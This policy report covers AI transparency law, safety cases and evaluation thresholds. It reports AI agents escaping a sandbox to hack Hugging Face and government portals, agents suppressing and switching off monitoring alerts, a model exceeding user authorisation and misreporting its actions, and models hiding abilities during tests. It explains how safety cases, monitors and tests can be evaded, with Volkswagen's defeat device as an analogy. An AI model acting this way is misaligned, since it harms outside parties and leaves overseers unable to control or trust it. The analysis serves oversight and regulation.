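If OpenAI announces that a new model is in the second cyber tier and not the third, a reader can check whether it has published a report, and whether the report includes test results and mentions outside evaluators. But the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", which tests OpenAI will use, or what score would put a model in the top tier. OpenAI says it sets the relevant scores in advance, but it doesn't publish them. Even a high score doesn't determine the tier, since the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

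Readers also cannot tell which tier is too dangerous to release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risk after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for those levels. British nuclear inspectors do publish figures for the risk they consider acceptable. Such figures can be wrong, as the reactor calculations showed, but publishing them lets outsiders challenge them.

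Some of OpenAI's practices are sensible. It treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may draw out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Readers can check the routine promises, such as an annual review and an explanation of important changes within 30 days, but they mostly have to trust OpenAI on security. The framework describes models running in a "sandbox", a closed computing environment, with outward connections restricted by default, but OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox two months after the framework was published.

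### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems entirely by themselves.

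| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weeks before the attack | OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, according to a later lawsuit |
| 11 July | The attack began; it lasted about two and a half days |
| Before 21 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and later told OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it publicly |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible |
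| 10 August | A California official said that SB 53 had not required a report |

KQED reports that Hugging Face, the victim, shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to Fortune, the first public account appeared on Hugging Face's blog.

The official at the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This follows from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it passes the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. Under this definition, the theft of a frontier model would not have to be reported if nobody was hurt.

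Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach arguably qualified, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks it "far from clear" whether the breach would require a report under the Californian, New York or Illinois law. The definition needs to be clearer, because a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it covers the most famous incident of the year.

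European law might not have required a report either. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. SB 53's model reports have a similar gap. They are due only when a developer makes a model available to others, which OpenAI had not yet done with these models.

OpenAI made its announcement ten days after the attack began, sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required. A reporting duty would therefore have changed little in this case, where the victim had already gone public, but it matters more when the victim has not noticed the attack.

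### The Medicare portal and other incidents

OpenAI's agents had already got into Australian government websites in June 2026, including the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. They reached non-public data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists foreign government databases holding sensitive health information among the intrusions that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. The intrusion was public by 16 November, when the state filed the complaint.

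SB 53 would not have required a report to California unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes, because reading private records injures nobody physically. Even a much wider definition of a reportable incident would have had limited effect, because the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, and a developer that monitors its agents badly discovers less to report. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the July attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

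A later problem looks closer to what SB 53 covers. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this by deception, and if the behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public could not easily find out whether OpenAI had done so, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The Office will publish only anonymized summaries, once a year from 2027.

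The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's within days, and that none of the incidents triggered SB 53. In August OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen the law.

### Enforcement so far

The attorneys general of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued OpenAI on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

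The suit's two claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges unfair competition, partly because OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, and a public nuisance, because its testing endangered the public. He wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties he seeks are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

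80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more than this sum. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, and the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just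 a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a subpoena gives the state much less information than a resident inspector would have. Still, the investigation produced the most informative number about these incidents, which SB 53's reporting system had not.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published six days before the suit, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Because companies hold much of the expertise, SB 53 leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

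Two people who wrote this defence know the law well but have some stake in its reputation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the *California Report*, where the approach originated, and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it sets no minimum level of safety. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the act "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. SB 53 does lack such a minimum, and the Carnegie writers do not really deny it. They call the act a first step and say California must get better at evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

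Their defence therefore depends on SB 53 producing evidence, as the Toxics Release Inventory did for pollution. So far its record is poor. The public learned about the Hugging Face breach from the victim, OpenAI's announcement and outside investigators. This failure does not discredit the whole approach, because a narrower definition of what companies may withhold would be fairly easy to write, and OpenAI has asked for a tougher law.

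Gaps in verification are harder to fix. California can read what companies send it and sue them after a violation, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a laboratory or test a model. The EU has more of these powers, and Illinois will require audits. But an auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework relies on unpublished scores and "holistic judgment", a company can pass the audit without anyone outside it knowing how much risk it has accepted.

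## The first safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case should close the gap left by an audit of a developer's framework, because the developer has to explain why its evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should be able to give this explanation both for developing a model and for deploying it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since written documents that provide part of such an explanation. Neither company needed a regulator to accept its documents before training or releasing a model.

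### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Most work on AI safety cases uses a classification from a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and his co-authors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later built on it, as Feakins and colleagues describe. The main forms of argument are:

- Inability: the model cannot cause the harm, even with a determined person helping it. The evidence is mostly failed capability evaluations.
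- Safeguards: the model might be able to cause the harm, but filters, monitoring and limits on its access would stop it. Testers try to defeat these barriers and record how often they succeed.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, and might get past the safeguards, but would not try. The evidence comes from how the developer trained the model, how it behaves, and what researchers can see of its internal workings.

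For a gas tank, an inability argument would be that the tank holds too little gas to hurt anyone, and a safeguards argument would rely on the relief valve. A trustworthiness argument has no real counterpart, because steel does not behave differently when an inspector is present. Clymer and his co-authors add another argument for much more capable systems, in which people defer to AI advisers that have proved credible, but somebody must still first show that the adviser is trustworthy.

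A real safety case would probably mix these arguments. A developer might show that a model knows too little biology to help with a weapon, but rely on safeguards to prevent its use in cyberattacks. The safeguards may also have to withstand both criminal customers trying to get round a filter from outside and a misbehaving model that the company uses for programming, which might be writing the filter's code.

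### An inability argument for cyberattack

In 2024 AISI researchers and their co-authors published a template for an inability argument about cyberattack. It works down from a claim about the whole system to threat scenarios, then to proxy tasks (safe tests that stand in for parts of a real attack), and finally to the results. Here is how a developer might fill it in for an invented model, X, which customers would use through a website but could not download or retrain:

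| Step | What the developer writes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing X in this way does not raise the risk of a serious cyberattack to an unacceptable level | The limit on risk is sensible, and nobody can use X in another setting |
| Threat scenarios | X could teach a beginner to attack a company, help an expert find unknown software flaws, or carry out an attack on a criminal's orders | No other route to serious harm matters |
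| Proxy tasks | X must break into a simulated company network and find flaws in test programs | A model that fails these tasks could not manage a real attack by another method |
| Test conditions | Testers give X hacking tools, expert prompts and ten attempts at each task | Attackers will not get more out of X than the testers did |
| Results | X fails every task | The failures are genuine |

The list of scenarios is a weak point, as the list of causes was for the gas tank. It would have missed the most famous AI cyberattack of 2026, the Hugging Face breach, because no criminal gave any orders.

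Proxy tasks should be easier than a real attack, because the developer needs to be sure that any model capable of serious harm would pass them. If a task requires a model to write its own code for breaking into a server, the model may fail and still be able to get into a real company with a stolen password.

The assumption about test conditions depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Suppose X succeeds at a task once in 200 attempts. The chance that testers see no success in ten attempts is

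0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95,

so they will probably record a failure. But an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Ten failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 26%.

Even a failed test may mislead, because a model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may hold back, and its score is then weak evidence of what it can do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) suggests that testers read the records of failed attempts to check that the model was really trying, train it on the test where they can, and compare models of different sizes. A larger model that suddenly does worse than a smaller one may be holding back.

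A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of the last four assumptions in the table, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that they all hold. The template's advantage is that a reviewer can see the assumptions and challenge them one by one, but according to Feakins and colleagues, it did not always make them visible. They point to its claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", which rests directly on test results, with no argument explaining why those results support so strong a claim.

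The bigger difficulty is that the newest models no longer fail. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI classified the model at that level in September. That autumn, teams of agents that OpenAI had set to attack its own defences found previously unknown flaws in its systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one of them, a flaw in the widely used data compression tool Brotli that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

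A developer cannot credibly claim that models like these are unable to help with a serious cyberattack. Inability arguments may still work for smaller models, or for harms where frontier models fail the capability tests. For cyberattacks, the developer of a leading model now has to show that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both are harder to test than inability.

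### Anthropic's sketches and risk reports

In 2024, Anthropic sketched what those harder arguments might look like. It imagined a model so capable that its developer could no longer rule out the model causing a catastrophe or interfering with safety tests. The model might insert weaknesses into code, hide its abilities until after release, or undermine a monitoring system it was helping to run. Anthropic recognised that this makes the argument circular, because the developer would need tests to show that the model was not sabotaging tests.

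One sketch relied on containing and monitoring the model, and another on showing that its training gave it no incentive to develop harmful goals. The sketch based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, best shows how much evidence such an argument would need. Researchers would look for patterns of internal activity associated with deception or harmful plans, then monitor the model for them during use and end any session in which a serious one appeared.

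To check that the method worked, they would test it on three models deliberately trained to misbehave. The patterns would have to appear whenever those models misbehaved, and not in harmless situations. The developer also could not use the patterns as a target in training, because that might teach a model to avoid them without changing its behaviour.

The sketch also includes an experiment to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities. Researchers would tell the model either that it was being tested or that it was talking to a real person, unmonitored. They would alter its internal activity so that it treated the statement as true. If it did much better at dangerous tasks in the unmonitored case, it was probably holding back in ordinary tests. If the scores matched, the developer would have some evidence that the tests measured the model's real abilities.

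All these results were hypothetical, and Anthropic thought none of its sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage. It also gave no figure for an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The biggest doubt about the interpretability argument is whether a model that researchers built to misbehave resembles one that became deceptive without anyone intending it. If it doesn't, the detectors could pass every check and still fail to detect a model of the second kind.

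Anthropic has since moved from sketches to reports on its actual models. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it judged very low but not negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, but criticised some of the reasoning. Anthropic's safety policy, rewritten in February 2026, calls for regular Risk Reports that bring together the threats, its models' capabilities, the safeguards and a judgement of the overall risk.

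These reports come closer to a safety case than a list of test scores does, because a reader can disagree with a particular step in the argument. They are still weaker than an offshore safety case, because Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is good enough, while an oil company cannot start production unless it persuades the regulator.

### OpenAI's conditions for training

OpenAI proposed applying safety cases before a model is finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can therefore learn to cheat if the grader rewards cheating.

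The technical guidelines therefore start with what the training rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes how developers would check training data with AI agents and by hand, and penalise models for exploiting flaws in a task. They would also track how often models recognise tests, and set limits that block further training. Graders would not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that learns which thoughts score badly may stop writing them down. Other guidelines cover containing and monitoring models.

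OpenAI also set out who should approve a run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that several senior people would review the safety case and that each should have a veto. The reviewers include the head or vice-president of the research group, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

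After an incident, staff would look for the root cause, write up what happened and disclose it publicly. They would also trace where a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) had already done damage, for instance by producing training data for other models.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. That assessment is justified, because most of its guidelines describe good precautions but don't yet explain why they are enough. The guidelines resemble the management-based rules for chemical plants, except that OpenAI imposes them on itself. To turn them into a safety case, OpenAI would have to make a claim about a particular run, such as an upper limit on the chance of another break-in, and show how the evidence supports it.

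In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that completing the full list would put the industry far ahead of its current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He is right, because a company that records only successful escapes will learn much less about its models. The American nuclear regulator counts near misses for the same reason.

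The separate vetoes are useful if the people who hold them judge independently. A head of safety may notice something that a research leader missed, but both work for a company that wants the model finished. Commercial pressure could affect all the reviewers at once, much as one flood can disable several backup generators.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is broader. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to others, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, when there is little evidence about how a new model will behave, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on evidence that the model is trustworthy.

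In the November account, OpenAI lists safety cases among its new processes. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The account describes how the company makes decisions, but a regulator would also want to see the argument behind a particular decision, including what the reviewers doubted and why they went ahead.

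### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence that these processes can stop work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller experiments and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted that run on 28 August.

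On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and question a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days of testing and repairs.

Most people had to take OpenAI's word that the 11-day pause was long enough. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement of 23 October, which said its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from the monitors. The claim is careful, since it does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit or one that the monitors would notice too late.

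The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then training had been running again for three weeks. A British nuclear inspector can require a company to get consent before it restarts a reactor, so checks can be done first.

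Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. This decision was separate from the pause. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it more often exceeded what the user had authorised and was less honest about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

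The two results are probably connected. Jain acknowledged that it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause and reuse the same base model for later versions.

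Withholding a finished model is a costly decision, and it compares well with the Nimrod case, in which officials approved work they had not read properly. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because safety and commercial interest pointed the same way, at least to some extent. thezvi notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as a normal product choice, because users would not have liked the model. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but the head of safety wanted to stop. Jain also called the bar for release "extremely high", but outsiders cannot tell from this how far short the model fell.

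### Outside assessors

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases.

Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

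- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is quite close to the outline of a safety case. The claims need to be assessed together, because if monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind sabotage, a record showing no attempts may only mean that nobody noticed them. In a good safety case, Apollo would have to say how much confidence in the third claim depends on the fourth.

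The terms of the work are reasonable in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter about what Apollo learns in conversations with OpenAI employees, which it may publish only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

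Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks the access OpenAI gives its assessors is far too narrow. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't have a substantive conversation with employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance unless it involves the company. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

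Von Arx's objection is strong because the most useful evidence may be something an assessor did not know to ask for. A Boeing employee raised the danger of a false sensor reading years before the 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA never heard about it. An assessor who can speak only to approved colleagues could easily miss a similar warning. The assessors can still criticise OpenAI in public, which QinetiQ never did with the Nimrod safety case, but they cannot stop a training run.

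Employees also need to feel able to object. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on a 2024 paper about safety cases for deceptive AI. The three warned in an open letter that staff might become less willing to speak about risks. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that their dismissal was unrelated to raising concerns. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without the evidence. But a safety case that relies on internal dissent is weaker if staff believe dissent is risky, even if they are wrong.

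### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and Habli, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, and Morgan, of York's law school, published their critique in March 2026, before OpenAI published its guidelines. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Clymer's and Buhl's groups both justified using safety cases for AI by pointing to the industries that already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this precedent offers little support unless AI researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

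Their main complaint is that much of the AI work starts too late. It consists of testing a finished model and treating it as safe to deploy if the tests find nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made good decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer that starts its safety case after training has already made the equivalent decisions. These might include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning humans cannot read.

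They would also have developers log each hazard and what they did about it. If a model has learned about chemical weapons from its training data, for example, the developer might not be able to remove all of that material, so it could train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further guardrails. Some risk would remain, and a named person would have to accept it or pay for more work. The log lets a reviewer see whether the developer could have removed a hazard earlier, when the remedy might have been more effective.

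This part of the critique seems right, and the later documents partly address it. OpenAI's September guidelines require evidence before and during training, make particular leaders responsible, and call for an account of the remaining risks. Its November account covers a model from research to release. But the September guidelines leave out pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model gains most of its knowledge. Feakins and colleagues warned against giving each stage its own safety case, because a decision at one stage may create a danger at another.

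Some of their other complaints are weaker. They object to reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, partly because Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and partly because the people who invented them meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that combining the two is a bad idea. Making somebody argue that a model is dangerous is a natural remedy for the confirmation bias that worried Leveson, and it is worth trying.

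Their use of ALARP leaves a difficulty too. They recognise that if a model might cause human extinction, the severity of the harm seems infinite, and suggest that ALARP helps with this. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing it, so a developer could never stop adding precautions. A finite value gives an answer, though an odd one. Suppose each of eight billion lives is worth £2 million. A precaution that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion is then worth

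8,000,000,000 × £2,000,000 × 0.000000001 = £16 million,

before anyone considers gross disproportion. The sum is easy, but nobody knows how to show that a precaution reduces the risk by one in a billion.

Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they say that AI lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. They also criticise earlier AI work for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable models. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, would probably agree. He argued in October that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and need backup systems like those in nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Tying leaders' performance reviews to safety is a start, but Robinson blamed the rush from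 one launch to the next, and companies can also use performance reviews to reward that rush.

The largest gap in OpenAI's documents is the lack of an outside judge. In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards for frontier AI but did not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had gone further and wanted companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

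They left open how to enforce this and what role governments would play. They also proposed basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the score at which its developer would have to produce a safety case.

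## Tests as legal limits: Volkswagen's diesel cars and AI evaluations

A law could set an evaluation threshold, meaning an evaluation result that triggers a legal duty, such as stricter safeguards, or bars a model's release. Regulators have limited car exhaust in a similar way for decades, using performance standards. For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official test but exceeded the limit on the road.

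### The laboratory test and the software that recognised it

A manufacturer may sell a car in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate covering it, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. To measure the exhaust, technicians put the car on rollers, so that its wheels turn while it stays in place, and drive it through a fixed pattern of speeds. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that the main American pattern lasts 31 minutes, covers 11 miles and averages 21 miles an hour. Regulators publish these conditions so that the test is fair and anyone can repeat it, but this also allows a manufacturer to program a car to recognise them.

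Volkswagen had a strong reason to do this. Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form harmful ozone. Feeding exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but creates more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles, while the rules required 120,000.

Contag and colleagues worked out how the software recognised a test by studying the engine's program and technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online:

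1. When the engine started, the software checked whether the temperatures and air pressure were consistent with a test. If they were, it set the engine to run cleanly.
2. It then tracked how far the car had travelled and how long this had taken.
3. It compared these figures with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered at each moment of a test.
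4. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, it could not be following any of those tests, and the software switched to the dirtier road settings.

The method for detecting tests did not have to be very accurate. Running cleanly for too long on the road did Volkswagen little harm, as long as the software never switched out of clean mode during a test. In December 2014, after California had begun investigating, new software for some Passats also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned when a car is tested on rollers.

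American law already banned such software as a "defeat device", which weakens emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as preventing an accident. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device of Volkswagen's type in 406. They also found a simpler one in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than the European laboratory test of about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test.

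### The road measurements

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly route. WVU Today (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

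In California's laboratory, the same two cars had emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half the limit or less. The researchers had warmed up the engines before the road tests, so cold engines could not explain the difference. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, but their results gave regulators good reason to investigate.

In September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' NOx emissions on the road were up to 40 times the standard. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and says that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars.

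### Designing for the test

The EPA had dealt with a very similar case in the 1990s. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) describes how makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to meet the limit in the official test and then save fuel on the road, which raised emissions. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* (also by Coglianese and Nash) puts the excess emissions at more than a million tons of NOx and says that they may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million.

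Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance standard is only as good as the test used to enforce it. A company that is free to choose how it reduces pollution may find a cheaper way to pass the test without reducing it. Regulators therefore have to anticipate how companies will respond to a test and keep looking for evasion after writing the rule.

A company can defeat the purpose of a test without deceiving anyone. Coglianese's essay *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of early American air bags. The official crash test used a dummy the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed air bags for people of that size. The air bags saved many lives but killed some children and smaller adults in minor accidents. His *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, also in The Regulatory Review, describes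 child-resistant medicine bottles that were hard for adults to open too. Some adults stopped closing them, which made poisoning more likely. A test of whether an AI model refuses dangerous biology questions could have a similar flaw if it didn't also check that the model still answers doctors' legitimate questions.

Other manufacturers' diesel cars in Europe also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Many manufacturers had not hidden what their software did, and claimed it was legal because the law has exemptions for some driving conditions.

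A European Union working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process (ICCT, 2014). From September 2017, new models had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. A driver spends 90 to 120 minutes taking the car through towns, along country roads and onto a motorway, while portable equipment measures the exhaust. Traffic makes every trip different, so software can't recognise the test by matching it to a fixed speed pattern.

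The EU at first let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. It later cut the multiplier to 1.43 and then to 1.1. Part of the allowance covered errors in the portable equipment, and part gave manufacturers time to adapt. Diesel cars approved under the new rules have generally been much cleaner on the road than earlier ones, though the scandal also gave manufacturers a reason to improve.

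### What an AI threshold must specify

Exhaust regulators at least agree on what a gram of NOx is. An AI regulator would first have to decide what to count. Suppose a law required special safeguards for any model that could complete half of a set of hacking tasks. It would have to settle at least six points:

| Point to settle | What can go wrong | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer submits a weaker version than the one it releases | Test the released version and one without its guardrails, and test again after major changes |
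| Tasks | The model has seen the answers, or the tasks leave out a real danger | Use new tasks that cover each route to harm named in the law |
| Elicitation | The testers get less out of the model than an attacker would | Fix the minimum tools, attempts, computing power and further training |
| Score | Testers disagree about what counts as success | Publish the scoring rules, including the treatment of cheating |
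| Margin of error | The result could fall on either side of the limit by chance | State how confident the testers must be, and who has to prove what |
| Consequence | The developer repeats the test until it gets a good result | Count every attempt, and say which safeguards or limits on release follow |

Even a model's name can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in cost and ability. A test result for Luna, the cheapest, would not show that Sol is safe.

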